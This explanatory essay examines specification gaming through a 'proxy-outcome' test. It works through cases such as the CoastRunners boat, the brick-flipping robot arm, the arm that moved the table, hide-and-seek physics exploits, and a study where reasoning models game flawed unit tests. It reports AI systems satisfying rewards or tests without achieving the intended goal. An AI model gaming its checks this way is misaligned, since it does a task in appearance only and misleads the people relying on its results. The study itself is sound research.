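# Meeting the Measure but Missing the Goal: The Proxy-Outcome Test for Specification Gaming

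## The test and its terms

Specification gaming is a failure in which an AI system does exactly what its instructions or scoring reward but doesn't achieve what people wanted. The standard definition comes from Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. *Specification gaming* (2020) defines it as "behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Many researchers call the same thing "reward hacking", though some use that name only for what happens during training. The first two examples in the DeepMind post don't involve computers. King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and his dinner turns to gold. A student who gets marks for correct homework copies another student's answers and learns nothing. By the time the post was published, the team had also collected around 60 examples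 from AI research.

The definition has two parts, which one can check separately. The measured proxy is the quantity that somebody scores or rewards as a stand-in for what people want. The intended outcome is the state of the world that the people who set the task wanted to bring about. Under the proxy-outcome test, a behaviour is gaming if it satisfies the measured proxy without achieving the intended outcome. In the homework example, the proxy is the mark and the outcome is a student who knows the material. Copying is gaming because it raises the mark without improving the student's knowledge.

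DeepMind's sense of "specification" is a little broader than "proxy" because it includes the training environment as well as the reward. A robot that exploits a bug in simulated physics therefore counts as specification gaming even if the scoring was sensible. The test works wherever the mistake lies, since it requires only a score and some independent knowledge of whether the intended outcome happened.

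### Rewards, policies and why anyone uses a proxy

Most of the older examples come from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment and receives numbers, called the reward. The training procedure adjusts the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions, so that the total reward over time goes up. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, gives the example of a household robot that gets positive reward for moves that bring a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. The designers want a tidy kitchen, but the reward is the only part of that goal that reaches the training procedure.

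Sometimes researchers don't reward the real goal because agents almost never reach it. In NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, the player wins by going to the bottom of the dungeon, taking an amulet and carrying it back to the surface, which is called "Ascension". A program can easily detect Ascension, but a beginner agent practically never achieves it, so a reward for Ascension alone would almost always be zero and the agent would have nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore commonly train on the game score, which goes up when the player kills monsters, collects gold or descends a level. According to Dharna and colleagues, many of the high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed near the top of the dungeon and repeatedly killed monsters there.

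Other goals are too slow and expensive to check directly. A person could in principle judge every step a robot takes, but even then the person's opinion is still a proxy. In a 2017 experiment, people watched a simulated hand from a single camera angle and judged whether it was grasping an object. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object so that it looked like a grasp. Some goals are too vague to score at all, and Dharna and colleagues give the example of a suitably polite tone of conversation.

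Reward for intermediate steps, like the mug moving toward the sink, is called shaping reward. It makes a hard task learnable, but it can also change which policy is best. Krakovna and colleagues note that this danger applies to shaping rewards that are not "potential-based", a term they don't explain. To make a shaping reward potential-based, the designer assigns every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, and gives the agent γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) for moving from *s* to *s*′, where γ is a factor at or just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ equal to 1, the shaping rewards along any path add up to Φ(end) − Φ(start), so a path that ends where it began earns none in total.

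In the computer game CoastRunners, players race boats and also get points for hitting targets along the course, which reappear after a while. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent on the score. The boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared, while it caught fire and crashed into other boats. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the course.

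### Four combinations

A behaviour satisfies its proxy or it doesn't, and it brings about the intended outcome or it doesn't.

| | Outcome achieved | Outcome not achieved |
|---|---|---|
| **Proxy satisfied** | Success, or *unexpected success* if the designers did not foresee the means | *Gaming* |
| **Proxy not satisfied** | *Unscored success* | *Honest failure* |

One example of each:

- Gaming: the CoastRunners boat outscores human players and never completes the race.
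- Honest failure: AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, lost the fourth game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, and the result said so.
- Unexpected success: AlphaGo won the second game of the same match with the help of a move that astonished the experts.
- Unscored success: a program solves a coding problem correctly and fails its tests, because one of the tests expects a wrong answer.

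Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) created that last situation deliberately in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. They gave language models ordinary programming problems with unit tests, which are automatic checks that compare a program's output with an expected value, and made one of the expected values wrong. A correct program fails that test, so it gets a worse result than a program that passes every test by giving the wrong answer on that input. They count submitting the second kind of program as gaming. In the default version, the model could also decline to submit anything.

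Most real cases are less clear-cut than the table. "Satisfied" suggests a threshold, but many proxies are scores that can always go higher. Human scores provide a natural threshold in the boat example, but in other cases someone has to choose one.

### Move 37

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was a "shoulder hit", a way of pressing on an opponent's stone. David Silver, who was there with the DeepMind team, said in an interview that Go players learn to play it on the third or fourth line from the edge of the board. AlphaGo played it on the fifth. Some onlookers thought the person placing the stones for the program had made a mistake.

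Google DeepMind's account of the project, *AlphaGo*, says the move had "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used". Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten 5–0 the year before, explains in a statement on Google Arts & Culture that this figure came from AlphaGo's calculations of how likely a player was to choose that move. It therefore measures how unusual the move was by human standards, not how good it was.

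Move 37 is an unusually clear case for the proxy-outcome test. AlphaGo was scored on winning under the rules, which was also what DeepMind wanted. It won, so it met both the measure and the goal, and only its means were surprising. The test therefore doesn't count this as specification gaming, however much the move contributed to the victory. Go players have since taken up ideas from AlphaGo's play, but the verdict would be the same if every professional still hated Move 37.

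The verdict on Move 37 would change if the goal were different. AlphaGo first learned how humans play from thousands of expert games. Judged as an imitation of human play, Move 37 fails, because the odds against a human playing it were ten thousand to one. The case feels easy because nobody at DeepMind wanted imitation for its own sake.

### Good for the algorithm, bad for the designer

Krakovna and colleagues explain that a loophole matters differently to researchers who develop learning algorithms and to people who need a task done. The researchers often use games to test whether an algorithm can find a high-scoring policy. They don't mind if the policy uses a loophole, and an ingenious one is, if anything, a good sign. For somebody who needs the task done, the same ingenuity is a problem. Krakovna and colleagues attribute this problem to the specification rather than the algorithm. They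 infer that an error in the reward can be harmless until a better algorithm is used, because a weak algorithm may miss an intricate exploit and settle for something closer to what the designer intended.

At least one case looks just like this. NetHack researchers use a smaller task in which the agent must reach a character called the Oracle, who lives somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels. In 2024 Martin Klissarov's team reached an unprecedented success rate of 40 percent, then found that the agent was staying on the first level, where it hunted for a monster called a yellow mold and ate it. Eating the mold makes the player's character hallucinate, so every monster on the screen keeps changing its appearance at random. Eventually a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the reward function registered a success. Earlier algorithms had not found this trick. The team suspected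 that their method discovered it because it explored better, but that is a guess about a single incident.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues have since provided more systematic evidence of a somewhat different kind. They compared four pairs of language models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and found that the rate of gaming rose by between 32 and 170 percent. Their definition of gaming has no outcome clause. They attribute part of the increase to the earlier models sometimes being unable to get far enough into a complicated task to exploit it. This fits the 2020 argument rather well, and it means that a model may have a low rate of gaming because it isn't capable enough to game the task.

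The Oracle episode also shows that the proxy alone is not enough to decide which column of the table a behaviour belongs in. A record-breaking success could have produced the same score, so the team could not recognise the gaming until they looked at the agent's play.

Krakovna and colleagues place novel solutions on a spectrum, from Move 37 at the desirable end to a simulated robot arm that flipped a brick instead of stacking it at the other. They acknowledge having no objective way to tell the two kinds apart. One half of their definition is harder to check than the other, because anyone can read the score, but the intended outcome is in the designer's head and is often half-formed. They also write in the DeepMind post that the false assumptions behind a bad specification are often details that never occurred to the designer. She may find out that she cared about those details only when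 an agent leaves them out.

"No objective way" probably means no way that is independent of what people want. If so, the admission is correct but does not invalidate the definition. Six years later, Dharna and colleagues, including Krakovna, are in much the same position. The same optimisation process produces both insights and loopholes, and the researchers leave it to human experts to tell them apart.

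### Who, how specifically, and what counts as failing

Informed people disagree about cases that fall between the brick and Move 37, such as an airline customer-service agent that used an upgrade to help a passenger and failed its benchmark. Most of these disagreements are about who names the intended outcome, how specifically they name it, and what counts as failing to achieve it.

Even for CoastRunners, the literature gives more than one intended outcome. The OpenAI team described it as finishing the race, Krakovna and colleagues as finishing as quickly as possible, and Dharna and colleagues as finishing ahead of the other players. Nobody has had to choose among these, because a boat that circles in a lagoon fails all three. A slow boat that finished last would meet the first but fail the other two.

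The outcome's level of description, meaning how specifically one states it, can reverse the verdict. Dharna and colleagues describe agents being trained to control armies in the strategy game StarCraft II. The agents learned to leave the area where they had control, so that the game's built-in AI took over and fought for them, which increased their rewards. This is an unexpected success if the outcome was simply to win the battle, but it is gaming, as the researchers saw it, if the trained agents were supposed to win the battle themselves.

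Some later definitions deal with such cases by considering how the AI gets its result. Google DeepMind (2025) describes specification gaming as an AI reaching its goals "but not in the way intended by the human instructing it", and gives the example of an AI that, when asked for cinema tickets, hacks the ticketing system to get seats that are already occupied. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues count any high-scoring action that developers or users did not intend. Under these definitions, the cinema hack counts as specification gaming whether or not the customer "got seats". But nobody at DeepMind intended Move 37 either, so "unintended" must mean something closer to "unwanted", and applying the definitions still requires deciding what people wanted.

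The result of the test depends on what counts as failing. The NetHack agents that camped near the top of the dungeon scored highly but did not Ascend, so they gamed the task. An agent that fought its way down to the tenth level and died there would also have scored many points without Ascending. Taken literally, the test classifies that as gaming too, though hardly anyone would agree. To separate the two cases, the outcome has to include something short of Ascension, perhaps progress toward the amulet or some prospect that more of the same behaviour would eventually lead to Ascension.

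## The robot arm that flipped the brick

The brick example also began with a reward for partial progress. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues describe training a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. They wanted to find out whether an agent could learn this with little enough practice to make training on real robots feasible. Their paper mentions the flip in part of one sentence.

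The simulated arm closely matched a real one in the team's laboratory at DeepMind. It had nine joints that the agent could move separately, six in the arm and three in the fingers. Each attempt, or episode, started with the arm in a random position and both bricks on the table. An episode lasted 150 steps of 50 milliseconds, so the agent had seven and a half seconds to build the stack.

The simplest reward gives the agent 1 for every step in which one brick sits on the other, and 0 otherwise. With that reward the agent made no progress, because random arm movements are very unlikely to grip a brick and then stack it. Popov and colleagues therefore added rewards for the earlier stages.

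| Stage | Condition | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching | The point where the fingertips would meet is inside an invisible box around the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasping | The first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stacking | The centre of the first brick is inside a small invisible box above the second brick | 1.0 |

The agent receives only the highest reward whose condition it meets, so a stacked brick earns 1.0 per step, not the sum of all three rewards.

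### How a flip counted as a grasp

The grasping condition depends on the height of the brick, not on the position of the fingers. Popov and colleagues reasoned that the required height was "only possible if the arm is holding the brick", so they could infer the grip from it.

Different points on a brick are at different heights, so a reward based on height depends on which point is measured. While designing the reward, the team chose the wrong point, and the agent got the grasping reward for flipping the brick. Popov and colleagues don't identify the point, but according to Krakovna and colleagues, it was on the brick's bottom face.

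As long as the red brick stays upright, the height of its bottom face equals the gap between the brick and the table, so that face looks like a sensible choice. Its height is zero when the brick stands on the table and 3 cm when the arm lifts the brick by 3 cm. If the arm turns the brick over, the bottom face ends up on top. Its height then includes the thickness of the brick, and it can pass the threshold without the arm holding anything.

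Measuring height from the brick's lowest point would have ruled out the flip, but it still wouldn't have measured grip, because a brick flung into the air also clears 3 cm for a few steps. The designers expected the brick to be high because the arm was holding it, but anything else that raises the brick that high satisfies the condition just as well.

### Which reward the flip earned

The agent flipped the brick to earn the reward for lifting, not the reward for stacking. Popov and colleagues attribute the flip to "a grasping reward calculated with the wrong reference point". This reward was a fixed amount, the same at 4 cm as at 10 cm. Krakovna and colleagues write in their summary that the agent "was rewarded for the height of the bottom face of the red block", which a reader would naturally take to mean that this was the reward for the whole task and that more height earned more reward.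 Their summary also includes a condition about not touching the block, which is absent from the published reward.

The fixed reward explains why the agent didn't put the red brick upside down on top of the blue one. If the reward had grown with height, that would have earned more, because the red brick's bottom face would have been higher still. With a fixed reward, it was just a harder way to earn the same grasping reward.

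In the published version, the designers rewarded stacking four times as much as grasping. The usual retelling also wrongly suggests that they forgot to reward stacking.

### Why an agent would settle for a quarter of the reward

Without discounting, an agent that flips the brick immediately and collects the grasping reward of 0.25 on each of the episode's 150 steps earns at most 37.5. Popov and colleagues report that policies with an average total reward above 100 robustly stack the bricks from different starting positions. An agent could even earn nothing for the first 112 steps, have the bricks stacked for the last 38, and still earn slightly more than one that flips the brick.

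An agent could earn more without stacking under the version of the reward that worked best. In that version, the grasping reward rises from 0.25 toward 0.5 as the lifted brick approaches its place on the other brick, so an agent could earn up to 75 without stacking, still well below 100. The team may have used different values from these published ones when the agent flipped the brick.

If the values were similar, the flip was never the best policy under the reward. The way the agent learned may explain why it would settle on the flip anyway. Popov and colleagues used a variant of Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient, an algorithm that trains two neural networks. One network estimates how much reward will follow an action. The other is the policy, which training gradually shifts toward actions with higher estimates. The agent discovers new movements by adding random noise to the policy's actions.

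An agent that has never stacked the bricks has never received the 1.0 reward, so its estimates give it no reason to try. Flipping a brick takes much less precision, so the agent is more likely to do it by accident. Once the policy has shifted toward flipping, most small changes to it lose the grasping reward and gain nothing. The policy is then a local optimum, better than all similar policies but not the best overall.

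This explanation is an inference, since Popov and colleagues don't analyse how the flip arose. But when they compared reward functions, agents that actually grasped the brick got stuck in much the same way. When the team rewarded only grasping and stacking, the agent slowly learned to grasp. Adding a reward for reaching made it learn to grasp much faster, but it got no further. When both bricks started on the table, it solved the full task only after the team added rewards that increased smoothly as the hand moved toward the first brick and as the first brick moved toward the second.

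### How shaping changes what is best

Popov and colleagues warn that a shaping reward "typically alters the solution to the optimization problem", as seems to have happened with the CoastRunners boat. In the brick task, stacking still earned the most reward, but the shaping reward created an easier behavior at which learning could stop before the arm learned to stack.

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that a potential-based shaping reward never changes which policies are optimal. They also proved that any other added reward may make a worse policy optimal, unless one knows more about the environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this result by showing that certain kinds of knowledge about the environment don't remove this risk for any other added reward.

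Ng and colleagues attribute some well-known bugs to shaping rewards that aren't potential-based. In one example, an agent learning to ride a bicycle received a reward for making progress toward a goal. It learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward forever.

The arm's grasping reward isn't potential-based either, because the agent receives it again at every step. Suppose the designers had instead given a potential of 0.25 to every state where the brick counts as lifted or stacked, and 0 to every other state. With γ equal to 1, the agent would earn 0.25 for lifting the brick and nothing more for continuing to hold it, and it would lose 0.25 if it put the brick back on the table. The wrong reference point would still make a flip count as a lift, but the agent would earn 0.25 per episode from this error instead of as much as 37.5.

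In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that, for several learning algorithms, an agent with potential-based shaping learns exactly as if it had no shaping but started with the potentials built into its estimates of future reward. With potential-based shaping, the wrong reference point would therefore give the agent too high an initial estimate for a flipped brick, which experience could later correct. With the reward that Popov and colleagues used, experience would only confirm the estimate, because the flipped brick keeps earning reward.

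However, the theorem of Ng and colleagues is about which policy is best, not whether an agent will find it. Stacking was already the best policy under the published values. Potential-based shaping would have made the flip much less rewarding, but an agent that never came across a stack would still have had no reason to build one.

### Two agents that did lift the brick

Popov and colleagues mention two other failures alongside the flip. One agent learned to grip the brick in a way unsuitable for stacking. Another did not stack because it would have stopped receiving the grasping reward before it began to receive the stacking reward.

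The refusal is easier to understand in an agent that is still bad at stacking. Suppose it is holding the brick, its attempts to stack succeed with probability *p*, and a failed attempt earns it nothing for the rest of the episode. If an attempt takes almost no time, trying is worth *p* per remaining step on average, while holding on is worth 0.25. The agent therefore does better by holding on unless *p* is above 0.25. Becoming that good takes practice, which at first lowers its reward. A long gap between the two rewards makes trying even less attractive.

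Under the proxy-outcome test, whether these two agents gamed the specification depends on the intended outcome. Both lifted the brick, so if the intended outcome is a lifted brick, they succeeded, however awkward the grip. If it is a stacked brick, they gamed the specification, because they met the grasping condition without stacking the brick. The flip is gaming in either case because the arm neither lifted the brick nor stacked it.

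Lifting is a reasonable goal in itself. Popov and colleagues also trained agents on grasping alone, and *dm_control* (2020), which describes DeepMind's software for simulated control tasks, includes a task that only requires raising a brick above a certain height. For the stacking task, though, the designers presumably wanted a grip that would let the arm go on to stack the brick. The awkward grip fails by that standard, but the agent that never stacked may have had an excellent grip.

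The test treats the two agents alike if stacking is the outcome, which is a little uncomfortable. The refusal looks like gaming because the agent avoided the goal to keep its reward. The awkward grip could be plain incompetence, since the agent may have tried to stack the brick every time and dropped it.

The verdicts also depend on which number serves as the proxy. So far it has been the grasping condition. If it is instead the total reward for the episode, the flip is an honest failure, because its score of 37.5 is poor compared with the totals above 100 that go with robust stacking. Someone who looked only at the scores could have told that the arm wasn't stacking, but would have had to watch it to learn that it wasn't grasping, because a flipped brick and a properly held one can earn the same 0.25 per step.

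### Repairing the specification

Krakovna and colleagues suggest a more complete description of what the designers wanted. The bottom face of the red brick should be high off the floor, its top face should be above its bottom face, and its bottom face should be aligned with the top face of the blue brick. The second requirement rules out the flip, and the third rules out a brick that the arm holds up away from the blue brick.

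They present this as a better specification and warn that it's easy to miss a criterion. It does leave several things open:

- If "aligned" means only that one face is directly above the other, the arm can hold the red brick in the air over the blue one. The specification would have to require contact as well.
- Even with contact, the arm may still be holding the red brick in place. The brick could fall as soon as the arm lets go.
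- Duplo bricks can rest on each other without snapping together. *dm_control* has separate tasks for these two outcomes: one requires the agent only to place a brick on top of another, while the stacking tasks require the bricks to snap together.

A different stacking task in *dm_control* rewards the agent only when a box is at a target position and the gripper is away from it. When the target is above the ground, the box can stay there only if something supports it, so the agent has to build a stack. The designers didn't need to describe every property of a stack because gravity enforces some of them.

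However, a stricter condition for success, such as requiring the arm to let go, can make the task harder to learn. An agent that earns reward for holding a brick has to give up that reward before it can get the larger one. The same kind of gap kept one of the 2017 agents from stacking. Designers may respond by adding more shaping rewards, each with its own assumptions.

Unlike the repaired specification, the stacking condition in the 2017 paper did not require the first brick to be the right way up. It required the brick's centre to be in the right place relative to the second brick, with some tolerance. An upside-down brick in the right position could presumably have passed, as could one the arm was still holding. Popov and colleagues suggest that on a real robot a contact sensor on the second brick could detect stacking instead. That would be easier to build, but a finger pressing on the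 sensor might also set it off.

Whether this is a defect depends on how specifically one describes the outcome. Someone who wants a finished tower needs the arm to let go, but a researcher studying precise positioning may not care.

### What the team achieved, and what came next

After the failures, Popov and colleagues trained policies that worked, and tested them from 1,000 random starting positions. The policy for grasping alone succeeded in 99.2 percent of the trials. The policy that started with the brick already in the gripper stacked it in 98.2 percent, and the policy for the full task succeeded in 95.5 percent. The team also published videos of the policies, so viewers don't have to rely on the stacking condition alone.

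If grasping and stacking failed independently at the first two rates, the full task would succeed about 97.4 percent of the time, slightly more often than it actually did. The three policies were separate, so this difference is only weak evidence, but it is what one would expect if some grips that counted as successful were still awkward for stacking.

The team also trained the agent without the intermediate rewards. They started each training episode at a random point along a trained controller's path to the stack, so the agent sometimes began with the task nearly done. This let it learn the full task from a reward of 1 for a stack and 0 for everything else. It needed about a million steps, which would take 16 robots less than an hour. With no grasping reward, the agent gained nothing by flipping the brick. But the method requires an existing controller, or a human demonstrator, that can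 do at least part of the task.

A year later, a DeepMind team with several of the same members tried another approach in *Learning by Playing*. Riedmiller, Hafner and colleagues (2018) argue that a shaping reward designed by the experimenter "inevitably" biases the solutions an agent can find. They prefer a simple reward for the final result, partly because it lets the agent discover new solutions that may be better than the expected one. Their method still rewards simpler achievements, such as touching something or moving an object, but it trains a separate policy for each reward. A scheduler decides which policy controls the arm at any moment, and all the policies learn from the shared experience.

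In such a system, a policy that flipped bricks to earn a minor reward would not compete with the stacking policy, which would still learn from the stacking reward alone. The flipping policy might waste time or happen to leave the brick somewhere useful. Separating the policies in this way protects the main task from mistakes in the minor rewards, but not from a mistake in the definition of a stack.

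Other designers have instead rewarded the means. *From walking to flipping*, a post by the robotics company Menlo, describes training a robot to grasp and flip an object, which in this case is what the designers want. The robot gets a small extra reward for moving like a human reference, so that it doesn't find just "any motion that earns task reward". This makes strange solutions less common, but it also discourages good ones that don't resemble the reference.

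Block stacking has become a standard exercise. *Responsive Noise-Relaying Diffusion Policy* (2025) includes placing a red cube on a green one among its nine tasks for comparing control methods. People who build such tasks know that their definitions of success may be flawed. *dm_control* notes that it is "surprisingly easy" to write a task that an agent can solve by a very different strategy from the one its designers expected. To find these "cheats", the developers of its main set of tasks ran a variety of learning agents on every task and revised the designs until they were satisfied. This method finds only the cheats that the available agents are good enough to discover.

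## Robots that reached the goal state by another route

In one of the eight simulated environments in OpenAI's *Ingredients for robotics research*, a robot arm has to push a block to a target position on a table. In 2018 a user, Chopra, reported that a trained arm had got the block to the target by moving the table. The case is now in *Specification Gaming Examples*, the list that accompanies DeepMind's post.

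Flipping a brick does not count as lifting it under any description of the task. But Chopra's block did reach the target, and other robots on the same list also produced the state their designers measured, by routes nobody had planned. Whether they gamed their tasks depends on what else the designers wanted.

### The arm that moved the table

The arm's reward depends only on where the block is. According to Farama Foundation's *Push*, the documentation for the current version of the task, the default reward is −1 at each step when the block is more than 5 centimetres from the target and 0 when it is closer. The alternative reward is the negative of the block's distance from the target. It isn't clear from the list which version Chopra used, but moving the table can raise either reward.

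The trick works because the simulation measures the positions of the block and the target relative to the room, not the table. Sliding the table therefore moves the block but not the target. The block and target both start within 15 centimetres of the gripper along each axis, so the table never has to move more than about 40 centimetres.

Chopra trained the arm with hindsight experience replay, a method that learns from failed attempts by treating the place where the block ended up as if it had been the target. This may explain how the arm found the trick. If the arm bumped the table by accident and changed the block's coordinates, the method would have stored the bump as a successful way to move the block to its new position. This is a guess, because the published description of the case is a single sentence.

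Pushing the table achieved the goal if the block only had to reach a fixed point in the room, perhaps so that another machine could pick it up there. It failed if the block was supposed to end up in a different place on the table, because the block never moved relative to the table. It also failed if a researcher wanted the arm to learn to push blocks, because the arm learned to push the table instead.

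Room coordinates can also cause the opposite error. Suppose the arm nudges the table by 10 centimetres and then pushes the block to exactly the spot on the tabletop that used to be under the target. The block is 10 centimetres from the target's coordinates, so the reward records a failure. If the designers care about the place on the table, the arm has completed the task, and this would be an unscored success.

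### The gripper that opened

Ecarlat and colleagues (2015) disabled the gripper on a robot arm. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, the arm forced the gripper open by hitting a box.

We can't use the proxy-outcome test to decide whether forcing the gripper open was cheating, because the list doesn't record the reward, which is the proxy. The paper's title, *Learning a high diversity of object manipulations through an evolutionary-based babbling*, suggests that the researchers wanted many different ways to handle an object rather than one particular way. If they scored variety, forcing the gripper open satisfied the measure and gave them more of what they wanted.

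Whether the arm gamed the task also depends on why the researchers disabled the gripper. If they wanted to see what an arm can do by pushing and hitting alone, it gamed the task by getting around that restriction. But if they wanted to know whether the search could cope with damage, an arm that gets its broken gripper working again is about the best result possible.

### Walking without feet

Cully and colleagues (2015) wanted a six-legged robot to have many gaits, so that it could switch if it was damaged. They evolved the gaits in simulation with MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best performer for every combination of characteristics that the researchers choose. They measured performance by speed and described each gait by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. One combination therefore called for a robot that moved fast without its feet ever touching the ground.

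*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018), a collection of anecdotes from people who evolve programs and simulated creatures, reports that the algorithm found a solution that puzzled the researchers. They watched a video and saw that the robot had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows.

Batra and colleagues (2024) had a very similar experience with a simulated humanoid, which they described to Dharna and colleagues. In the usual version of this task, the robot has to walk forward as fast as possible, and the attempt ends if its torso drops below a certain height. The cutoff saves computing time. It also makes learning easier, because the algorithm judges each action by all the reward that follows it. Without the cutoff, if a robot walked well for ten seconds and then thrashed on the floor, the thrashing would count against the good steps.

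Batra's team removed the cutoff to see what gaits would appear. Their algorithm encourages new behaviour as well as high scores, and they used it to explore the full range of foot contact, from 1 for a foot that never leaves the ground to 0 for a foot that never touches it. They had assumed that 0 was impossible. The humanoid immediately fell over and pushed itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air. Foot contact was close to 0 for both feet.

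In the usual version of the task, the cutoff would end the attempt as soon as the robot fell, so this gait would score almost nothing. Dharna and colleagues point out that such cutoffs also filter out movements that work. For anyone who just wants the robot to get across the room, sliding on its hips would be a success.

### How the verdict depends on the description

One can describe what people wanted from each robot at three levels: the end state the designers measured, the change they wanted in the world, and the skill they wanted the robot to learn. The table gives the verdict for one plausible description at each level. Some of the skills are examples of what a person might want, not what these researchers wanted.

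| Robot | End state measured | Change wanted in the world | Skill to be learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm that moved the table | Block close to a point in the room: *unexpected success* | Block in a new place on the table: *gaming* | Pushing a block: *gaming* |
| Arm that forced its gripper open | A new way of handling the box, if variety was the measure: *unexpected success* | Box under the arm's control: *unexpected success* | Managing without a gripper: *gaming*. Coping with damage: *unexpected success* |
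| Six-legged robot | Fast movement with no foot contact: *unexpected success* | Robot somewhere else: *unexpected success* | Walking upright with light steps: *gaming* |
| Humanoid | Forward movement with almost no foot contact: *unexpected success* | Robot somewhere else: *unexpected success* | Walking on two legs: *gaming* |

Every verdict in the column for the measured end state is a success because that column only restates the proxy. Any behaviour that satisfies the proxy also achieves that outcome.

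An arm can sometimes satisfy this level by doing nothing. The environment draws the target from a square with sides of 30 centimetres, and the Farama documentation mentions no rule that keeps the target away from the block's starting position. The block only has to be within 5 centimetres of the target, and a circle of that radius covers about 9 percent of the square. In up to 9 percent of attempts, then, the block starts close enough for the arm to get the full reward by staying still, even if it has learned nothing.

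Let *P* be the set of behaviours that satisfy the proxy and *O* the set of behaviours that achieve the intended outcome. A behaviour is gaming if it is in *P* but not in *O*. Adding a requirement to the outcome can only remove behaviours from *O*, so it can reclassify a success as gaming but never the reverse.

At one extreme, the designers require exactly the movement they had in mind, so *O* contains only that movement. Any unexpected movement then counts as gaming, even one that everyone prefers to the original plan. At the other extreme, they require only what the reward measures, so *O* contains all of *P* and gaming is impossible. For example, the CoastRunners boat succeeds if the goal is to collect points.

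This pattern holds only when one description adds requirements to another. In the gripper row, the two skills are managing without a gripper and coping with damage, and neither is a stricter version of the other. More detail wouldn't settle which goal is right, so somebody has to ask the researchers what the experiment was for.

In everyday use, people choose a middle level without saying so. *Specification Gaming Examples* describes a four-legged robot that was supposed to carry a ball on its back. It dropped the ball into a leg joint and wiggled across the floor without letting the ball hit the ground. This is gaming if the designer wanted the ball carried on the robot's back, but not if she only wanted it to cross the room.

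Asking what the result is for often helps. In another entry, an agent that could change its own body grew extremely long legs, fell forward and landed on the goal. But people usually want a walking robot that can go on to the next place, and this one can make only one trip. That is a reason to reject the fall without requiring any particular gait, so an equally strange body that could keep moving would pass.

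### Writing the outcome down first

If the verdict depends so much on the description of the goal, the designers could write that description before they see what the robot does. That would stop them from widening the goal to include a surprise they liked or narrowing it to exclude one that embarrassed them. For the same reason, medical researchers register what a trial will measure before it starts.

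The remedy works less well on these four robots than one might hope. The Farama documentation describes the pushing task as moving a block to a target position "by pushing with its gripper". If this had been the agreed outcome in 2018, an arm that moved the block to the target by shoving the table with its gripper would still have satisfied it. The description specifies the means but not what the gripper has to push. Most readers will assume it is the block, but they are relying on common sense rather than the text, and the purpose of the text was to avoid relying on anyone's later judgement.

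Written descriptions also contain ordinary mistakes. The same documentation restricts the target to the top of the table in one place and allows it in mid-air in another, though an arm can hardly get a block into mid-air by pushing it along a surface.

Batra's team misjudged what the walking robots could do. They chose foot contact as the measure in advance and assumed that zero contact was impossible. People are unlikely to write down which gaits they would accept in a category they expect to stay empty. Lehman and colleagues report that researchers who run evolutionary experiments often discover that they asked for something very different from what they thought they were asking for.

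When an unforeseen behaviour satisfies the written outcome, the designer can keep to the text and call the moved table a success, although she can see that it is useless to her. Or she can revise the text and call the behaviour gaming, but then she is again judging after the fact.

The remedy doesn't seem to have failed completely, as long as the designer reports both versions of the text. The original still shows what she forgot, and the revised version applies to the next robot.

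Open-ended searches are a harder case. Cully's and Batra's teams wanted gaits they hadn't thought of, and a detailed list of acceptable gaits would have ruled those out.

### Flawed rewards and permissive environments

Dharna and colleagues divide such cases by where the mistake lies. In one group, the reward is flawed, so the agent stays within the rules and scores highly without serving the designers' goal. Designers usually have to change the reward to fix this. In the other group, the reward may be reasonable, but the environment has a bug or lacks a constraint that the designers took for granted, so they usually have to change the environment.

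The humanoid is grouped with the cases involving permissive environments, where "the objective may accurately represent the desired outcome". Cases in that group can pass the proxy-outcome test because an agent that earns a reward measuring what people want has both satisfied the proxy and achieved the outcome. Only the means are wrong, and the means count in the test only if the designers made them part of the outcome.

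The same group includes a game of hide-and-seek that Baker and colleagues (2020) set up in a physics simulator. One team of agents earned reward for staying hidden and the other for finding them. In an early version without boundaries, the hiders picked up a wall and ran backwards with it forever, so the seekers never saw them. In a later version, the seekers climbed onto boxes and "surfed" to the hiders' shelter, which they could do because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders found they could get rid of a ramp by forcing it through the outer wall at just the right angle.

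All these agents hid or sought successfully, so they are unexpected successes under the rules of the game alone. But the designers wanted strategies that a human player might try, without exploiting flaws in the physics, and the agents gamed the task by that standard.

Dharna and colleagues admit that the boundary between their groups is fuzzy. The researchers stopped the endless running with both walls and a penalty for leaving the area, so that case could fit in either group. So could the moving table. Designers could bolt the table down, which changes the environment, or measure the block's position relative to the table, which changes the reward. Bolting the table down prevents the arm from moving it, but with the relative measure, an arm might still jerk the table out from under the block and so move the block across the tabletop without touching it.

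A more serious difficulty is that they call both groups reward hacking. They define it as finding an effective but unintended way to get reward. This definition doesn't require the outcome to fail, so the humanoid counts even if it did everything Batra's team wanted. The 2018 collection lists the elbow-walking robot among solutions that researchers had thought impossible or that were more elegant than they expected, while the 2026 collection lists it as an "exploit" similar to the humanoid's. The two collections, which share Joel Lehman as an author, therefore classify the same behaviour differently.

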